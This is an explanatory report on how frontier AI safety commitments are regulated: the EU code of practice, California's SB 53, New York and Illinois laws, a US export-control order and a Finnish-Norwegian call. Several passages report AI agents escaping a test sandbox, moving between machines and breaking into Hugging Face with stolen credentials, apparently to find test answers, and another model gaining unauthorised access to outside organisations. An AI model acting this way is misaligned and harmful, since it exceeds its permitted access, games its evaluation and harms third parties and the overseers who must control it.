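If developers already did most of what the code requires, it would be hard to call the code excessive, but it would also change less. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published by Oxford's AI governance institute, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents for the 16 safety commitments in the third draft. For each measure in those commitments, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and copied out relevant passages. The documents included safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany releases.

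For most of the measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the claim that the drafters had invented unworkable duties, since several competitors had already described doing something similar. It does not show that the whole industry met the draft, because five companies out of more than a dozen can be a minority, and a relevant passage may describe a weaker version of the measure, or a plan. Stelling and colleagues said they were not judging legal compliance.

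Campos, who also co-wrote the study, thought the commitment on accepting risks mostly generalized existing practice, except for its requirement that thresholds be measurable.

Campos and Papadatos saw bigger changes in the analysis of risk. Companies usually tested whether a model had a dangerous capability but did not estimate how likely it was to cause harm. The code requires an estimate, though it can be as rough as "moderate" or "critical". Campos hoped for ranges, such as a 1 to 10% chance that someone uses a model to kill more than a thousand people. He suspected that some companies already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. Describing risk scenarios would also be new for many companies, which tended to refer to "bio threats" without saying how an attack might happen. Without those details, outsiders have little basis for arguing that a threshold is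 too high.

The list of four risks was also a change, because companies had been choosing their own risks to cover. Papadatos found no framework that covered all four comprehensively as of July 2025.

### Which text followed which

The EU code followed the summit texts on most of the matters they share. The first draft required companies to define a tier of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is very close to the Seoul wording of six months earlier. The idea of a threshold at which a developer has to stop passed from the companies' own policies into the Seoul Commitments and then into the EU code. It cannot have come from the Act, which contains no such threshold.

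Some of the drafters also had ties to Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. According to Campos, the vice-chair Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl had been an early member of its staff. This doesn't prove that either of them brought the Seoul language into the draft, but the drafters would probably have known about it even without Article 56.

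Soder and Prović reached a similar conclusion from the content. They found that the Hiroshima and Seoul texts and the British and American guidance already shared the main elements, and that the code gave "legal weight to emerging international norms". They contrasted this with the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world adopt EU rules in order to sell in Europe. They made an exception for the copyright chapter because it comes from existing EU law.

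Caroli goes further and describes the AI Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima Code, which is too broad because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the G7 began its work, and Parliament had drafted duties for foundation models by mid-2023. The claim does fit the recital on systemic risks, which repeats much of the Hiroshima list. It may also fit the decision to use codes, given the paper from France, Germany and Italy.

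The code could still influence governments and companies outside the EU. Papadatos expects global companies to find it easier to follow one set of procedures everywhere, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicts that the EU's rules will offer lessons for other governments. The AI Office must take international approaches into account whenever it revises the code, but the Paris and New Delhi summits produced nothing new on severe risks for it to consider.

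## What signing the EU code changes in law

The EU Code of Practice creates no legal duties. A developer's duties come from the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Signing the code changes how a developer proves that it meets those duties.

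### Which duties apply to whom

| Who | Duty | Article of the Act | Part of the code that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | 53 | Transparency chapter |
| | Give companies that build on the model the information they need | 53 | Transparency chapter |
| | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Copyright chapter |
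| | Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | None (the Commission has a separate template) |
| Only developers of models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold | 52 | None |
| | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 55 | Safety and security chapter |

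A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models, but only from August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office therefore can't yet enforce them for a model from early 2025, even if the company still sells it.

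### Why the code is weaker than a standard

Articles 53 and 55 give a developer three ways to show that it complies:

- It can follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This gives it a "presumption of conformity", so the regulator has to assume that it complies with whatever duties the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
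- Until such a standard exists, it can "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
- It can show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer tested its model properly for hacking ability. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that it had complied. If the developer had followed the code, its records would count as evidence, but the Commission could still find that they fell short of Article 55. That finding would be awkward, because the Commission has publicly called the code adequate and the developer would cite this in court.

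Some doubt about the code's status remained until July 2026, when the EU adopted a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It adds that developers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (For models with systemic risk it cites Article 54(2), which is about representatives of foreign companies. This is probably a slip for Article 55(2).)

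The Commission made that assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, it concluded that the code met the Act's requirements but remained subject to monitoring and possible changes. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately found the code adequate. These findings let signatories use the code as evidence but did not extend that option to non-signatories.

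The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which was a stronger form of approval. The Omnibus removed this power before the Commission had used it for the code. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result.

### OpenAI and Meta under the same Act

OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not, but if either company releases a new model with systemic risk in the EU, it must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

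OpenAI, which signed the code, gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model, as the code requires. It then has to show that it followed the code, but not that the code's methods are good enough. Meta, which rejected the code, has to show both that its own methods satisfy the Act and that it followed them. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that companies in Meta's position compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, so Meta might still end up writing a long document organised around the code.

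The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has the same powers over both companies:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
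4. It can impose a fine.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models is much stronger than anything in the summit texts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute could only wait for companies to grant the access they had promised at the Bletchley summit.

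In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act.

The procedure for imposing a fine is slower. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes.

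According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to provide information properly or does not comply with other requests. The ceiling is:

**maximum fine = 3% of T or €15 million, whichever is higher**

where T is the company's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so that is the ceiling. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a large developer, losing access to the European market could easily cost more than the fine.

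The Commission cannot fine OpenAI or Meta merely for departing from the code; it would have to show a breach of the Act itself. If both companies skipped independent evaluation, OpenAI would have broken a promise, unless one of the code's exceptions applied, and lost its best evidence that it complied with the Act on that point. Meta, which made no such promise, could argue that Article 55 does not mention outside testers. OpenAI could argue the same, but less convincingly, because it signed a document that treats outside testing as part of compliance.

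Refusing to sign has a legal advantage wherever the code goes further than the Act. Signing may reduce a fine, since the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount. This presumably helps a company that kept most of its commitments but does little for one that ignored them.

If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during an investigation, the Commission can also make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. Companies that never signed the code can make such an offer too.

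### Who signed and who refused

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, and had also made the Seoul Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed, but had not made the Seoul Commitments | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
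| Publicly refused | Meta |

The first two rows show the 21 companies that the European Commission lists without any restriction. Some of the smaller ones may not have signed the safety chapter, which, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only part of the code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed all three chapters but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

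Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act. The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty. It is probably right for a company that intends to follow every measure, because the company knows in advance what the regulator accepts. But a company that expects to depart from some measures would, by signing, give the regulator evidence to use against it.

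The EU code's signatories overlap only partly with the companies that published a safety framework after making the Seoul Commitments. Of those twelve companies, six signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta, G42, Naver, Magic and Nvidia did not sign, though some of them may not offer a model in Europe for which the safety chapter would be useful. Mistral and IBM signed the code without having published the framework they promised at Seoul. The legal benefit of signing may have persuaded them to act when their public promise had not, although the code also lets them keep most of the details confidential.

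### Is the code voluntary only in name?

The code is arguably voluntary only in name, because a developer that refuses to sign still has all the same duties and will find it harder to prove that it complies with them. There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models that it could follow instead. The Commission says in its FAQ that signatories enjoy "increased trust", which implies less trust for everyone else, and its 2025 guidelines warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can both declare the code adequate and investigate developers who decline it, which gives it considerable influence over their choice.

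The Act expressly provides for other ways to comply, and companies are using them. Meta has stayed outside the code since July 2025 without any publicly known penalty. xAI signed part of the code and combined it with its own methods, and the Commission accepted the partial signature. The Omnibus also made the code slightly less binding by removing the power to give it general validity.

The reply is right about the law. In practice, a company that refuses to sign mostly faces more paperwork and more attention from the regulator, which a company of Meta's size can handle much more easily than a small developer with two lawyers. It is also unclear how open the option of complying through "alternative adequate means" is, because the Commission has not published an example that it accepted. Developers will learn much more from the first decision on a non-signatory's evidence than from the wording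 of the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but kept the rules for general-purpose models and the enforcement start date (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*).

It also gave the AI Office new powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these products, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Act's provisions on the models themselves do not include a power to enter premises.

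Formal enforcement powers are supposed to be a fallback. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials and developers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. They had been going on for a year, and the Commission expected them to continue.

In July, before the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that researchers and civil society groups were urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, thought the first three to six months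 of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers, found the AI Office's approach before August very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

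The documents were headed "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules on AI products, a company does not have to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101 makes no such exception for models, so a developer would be taking a risk by ignoring the request.

The Commission's public tone sharpened in September. On the 11th, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

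In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covered the Hugging Face case and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, without naming the companies. On security, the AI Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

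Signing the code did not protect either company from an investigation. It may have made the paperwork easier, but the AI Office still wanted more than they had volunteered.

The investigation may fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no authority over them, and the code cannot settle the question. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents broke into real servers, but the Act's definition of such testing fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no power under the Act over the stage at which a loss of control might first occur, which would be a serious gap in a law that lists loss of control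 as a risk.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or formal proceedings aimed at a fine against a developer of a general-purpose model. The only actions on the public record were requests for information and one reported investigation.

Limited staff may slow further action. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The Omnibus added a requirement that the Office receive "adequate resources", without giving a figure. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

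Fines would also cause political friction with the United States, since most of the leading developers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission will not impose one. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends, and each formal request for information restarts that period, with an overall limit of ten years.

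## American laws that make published safety frameworks enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, without the EU's intermediate step of a code for companies to sign. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislators took the idea from existing practice, noting in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

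A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six state bills with the Seoul Commitments, the EU code and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

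### Who has to comply, and with what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, counting their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties.

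| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Before or at release |
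| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also about compliance with their frameworks | Always, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

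The EU's rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, but California's duty on internal use does. In most other ways the Californian law is narrower. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. The definition does not cover discrimination or mass manipulation.

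Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

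Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped safety test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This is a weakness because an employee is often the only person who could tell the state that a company has ignored its own framework.

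### How a promise becomes a duty, and why a company might promise less

If a large developer's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the developer has a legal duty to keep that promise once the framework applies. If it skips the test, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If it also tells the public that the test took place, the false statement is a separate violation. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers.

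The statute lists ten topics that a framework has to cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. It mostly leaves the content to the company, which only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer could cover outside assessment by writing that it seeks outside views on biological risk where appropriate, but a prosecutor could prove a breach of a more specific commitment much more easily.

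A company that makes more precise promises takes on more legal risk, which gives companies a perverse incentive to be vague. The law partly remedies this by requiring a company that weakens its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so journalists and rivals can see what it dropped. But the reasons do not have to satisfy anyone, and the law does not forbid a company to weaken its safeguards.

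The incentive's strength in practice is unclear. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is probably too little to make a company rewrite its safety policy. Lawyers may worry more about the lawsuit itself and the documents it would expose. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Fear of liability could explain this, but competition explains it at least as well.

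Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and public bodies checking their claims. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. The checking is less developed than the company practices, because SB 53 gives no agency a general power to write detailed rules or inspect models. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers only have to disclose how far outsiders were involved.

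### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In her December memorandum, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

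| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | Early July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

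New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write rules under the Act. The office may be able to reduce the vagueness problem by spelling out what an adequate framework contains. However, CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the Act.

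The Illinois law goes furthest on verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Critics of the Seoul Commitments wanted this kind of check. However, an auditor can only assess whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself.

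None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In California, a developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model, but no official has to read the report first. Since developers sell the same models nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

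### Accusations and lawsuits since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as able to contribute to serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul promises, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that the company had launched it without them (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general has not publicly brought a case over the release.

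The dispute illustrates the incentive problem, because OpenAI's defence depended on an unclear sentence it had written itself. The Midas Project's founder also pointed out how little the law demands, which makes a breach look worse but limits what a successful case could achieve.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 exposed a different gap. According to KQED, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their safety filters to measure this accurately. The models were in a closed environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own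 models were responsible.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. State officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only if it comes from a risk on the billion-dollar scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED goes too far in saying that the exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running.

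Wiener still told KQED in July that the law was strong. Pho reported that by September, Wiener was saying Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court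 has ruled on these claims.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for a penalty, whereas Bonta also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in place, so a developer that complies with it can still face a suit like this one. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The European Commission has stronger means of getting such information.

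### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI since 2025. Congress first considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws to avoid "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after it.

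Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where Congress does so. Two drafts in 2026 would have used this power.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

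Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws.

Neither had become law by early December 2026. Under these proposals, pre-emption would not necessarily mean deregulation. Two audits a year is more than any state requires, and no state law lets officials block a release. If the Senate version replaced SB 53, California might end up with stronger rules for frontier models, provided that Congress kept these provisions in the final bill and the government used them. If Congress passed only the override, the states would lose their rules without getting federal ones in return.

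Companies have also proposed laws. In 2025 Anthropic published a model transparency law that legislators could adopt at any level of government. CSIS found this text and the Seoul Commitments the lightest of the nine it compared, and was surprised that Anthropic's contained no security measures. In June 2026, just after the government had blocked two of its models without a transparent statutory process, Anthropic went much further. It said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through such a process, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

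### The export-control directive of 12 June 2026

Until that month, federal policy on testing frontier models was voluntary. Five leading developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluate models before release. An executive order in early June created a broader voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, because under US export law sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export.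 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not reliably tell which were foreign.

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

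The directive took two of the world's most capable models off the market within a day. No code of conduct has had a comparable effect, and SB 53 could not have had one. The directive was based on general powers over sensitive exports, not on the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul Commitments or Anthropic's safety framework.

The export-control order issued to Anthropic is a poor substitute for a safety law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet in advance. The order concerned who could use the models, so it would not have stopped a dangerous American user if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export-control law unprecedented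 and reported doubts about its legality. A company might well prefer a statute with clear conditions, even a strict one, to an order like this.

### One missing report under three regimes

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion has made the Seoul Commitments and signed the EU Code of Practice. The developer says in its framework that it will publish a safety report with every new frontier model. In early 2027 it releases a model in California and the EU without the report, which it publishes six weeks later.

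| | Seoul Commitments | EU AI Act, for a signatory of the code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company broke | Its promise to follow its own framework | The code, if the AI Office did not get its report by release; possibly the Act | The duty to publish a report by release, and probably the duty to follow its framework |
| Who can act | Nobody with legal powers | The Commission, through the AI Office | The California attorney general |
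| Maximum fine | None | €600 million, if there is a breach of the Act | $1 million per violation |
| Can officials take the model off the market? | No | Yes | No |

The Seoul commitments do not require a report on each model, so the company has broken only its promise to follow its framework. Journalists and watchdog groups can point this out. The company can reply that it needed more time, or change its framework and explain why. Its home government may ask questions, but the commitments give it no power to demand an answer.

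In the EU, the missing public report may not matter, because the code's main report goes to the AI Office in confidence. If the AI Office received that report on time, the company has probably complied. If it did not, the company has broken the code, but not necessarily the Act. The AI Office would first ask for documents. If these showed that the company had assessed the model properly but sent the report late, a large fine would be unlikely. If they showed that the company had never assessed the model, it would have breached Article 55, and the Commission could fine it or restrict the model.

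**California.** The company violated SB 53 on the day of release because the statute itself requires the report, regardless of what the company had promised. Publishing six weeks later does not undo the violation, though it might reduce the penalty. Failing to follow its own framework is probably a second violation. If the company had assured customers in the meantime that it was following its framework, that could be a third. The law does not explain how to count violations, but if there are three, the most the company could owe is $3 million, or roughly 75 minutes of its turnover. Customers and competitors cannot sue under this part of the law, and the model stays on sale throughout.

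California's case would be the easiest to prove, since anyone can check whether the report was online on release day. The company could have avoided the second violation by deleting the promise from its framework before the release. It would then have had 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

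## The Paris Call of November 2026

The EU and California can each enforce their AI laws only in their own markets, and neither law clearly covered the 2026 tests in which AI models broke into outside organisations. Some governments wanted an international response. On 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council was due to discuss AI, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

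In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories write that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards on their tests, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name a company, but the description closely fits the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The signatories also cite warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They call on:

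- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN member states to "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

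The leaders asked companies to put mandatory testing into their own protocols but did not promise to pass a law requiring it, so a company could remove the requirement by changing its protocol. The proposed institution would also need agreed capability thresholds, which governments promised at Seoul in 2024 but do not appear to have produced.

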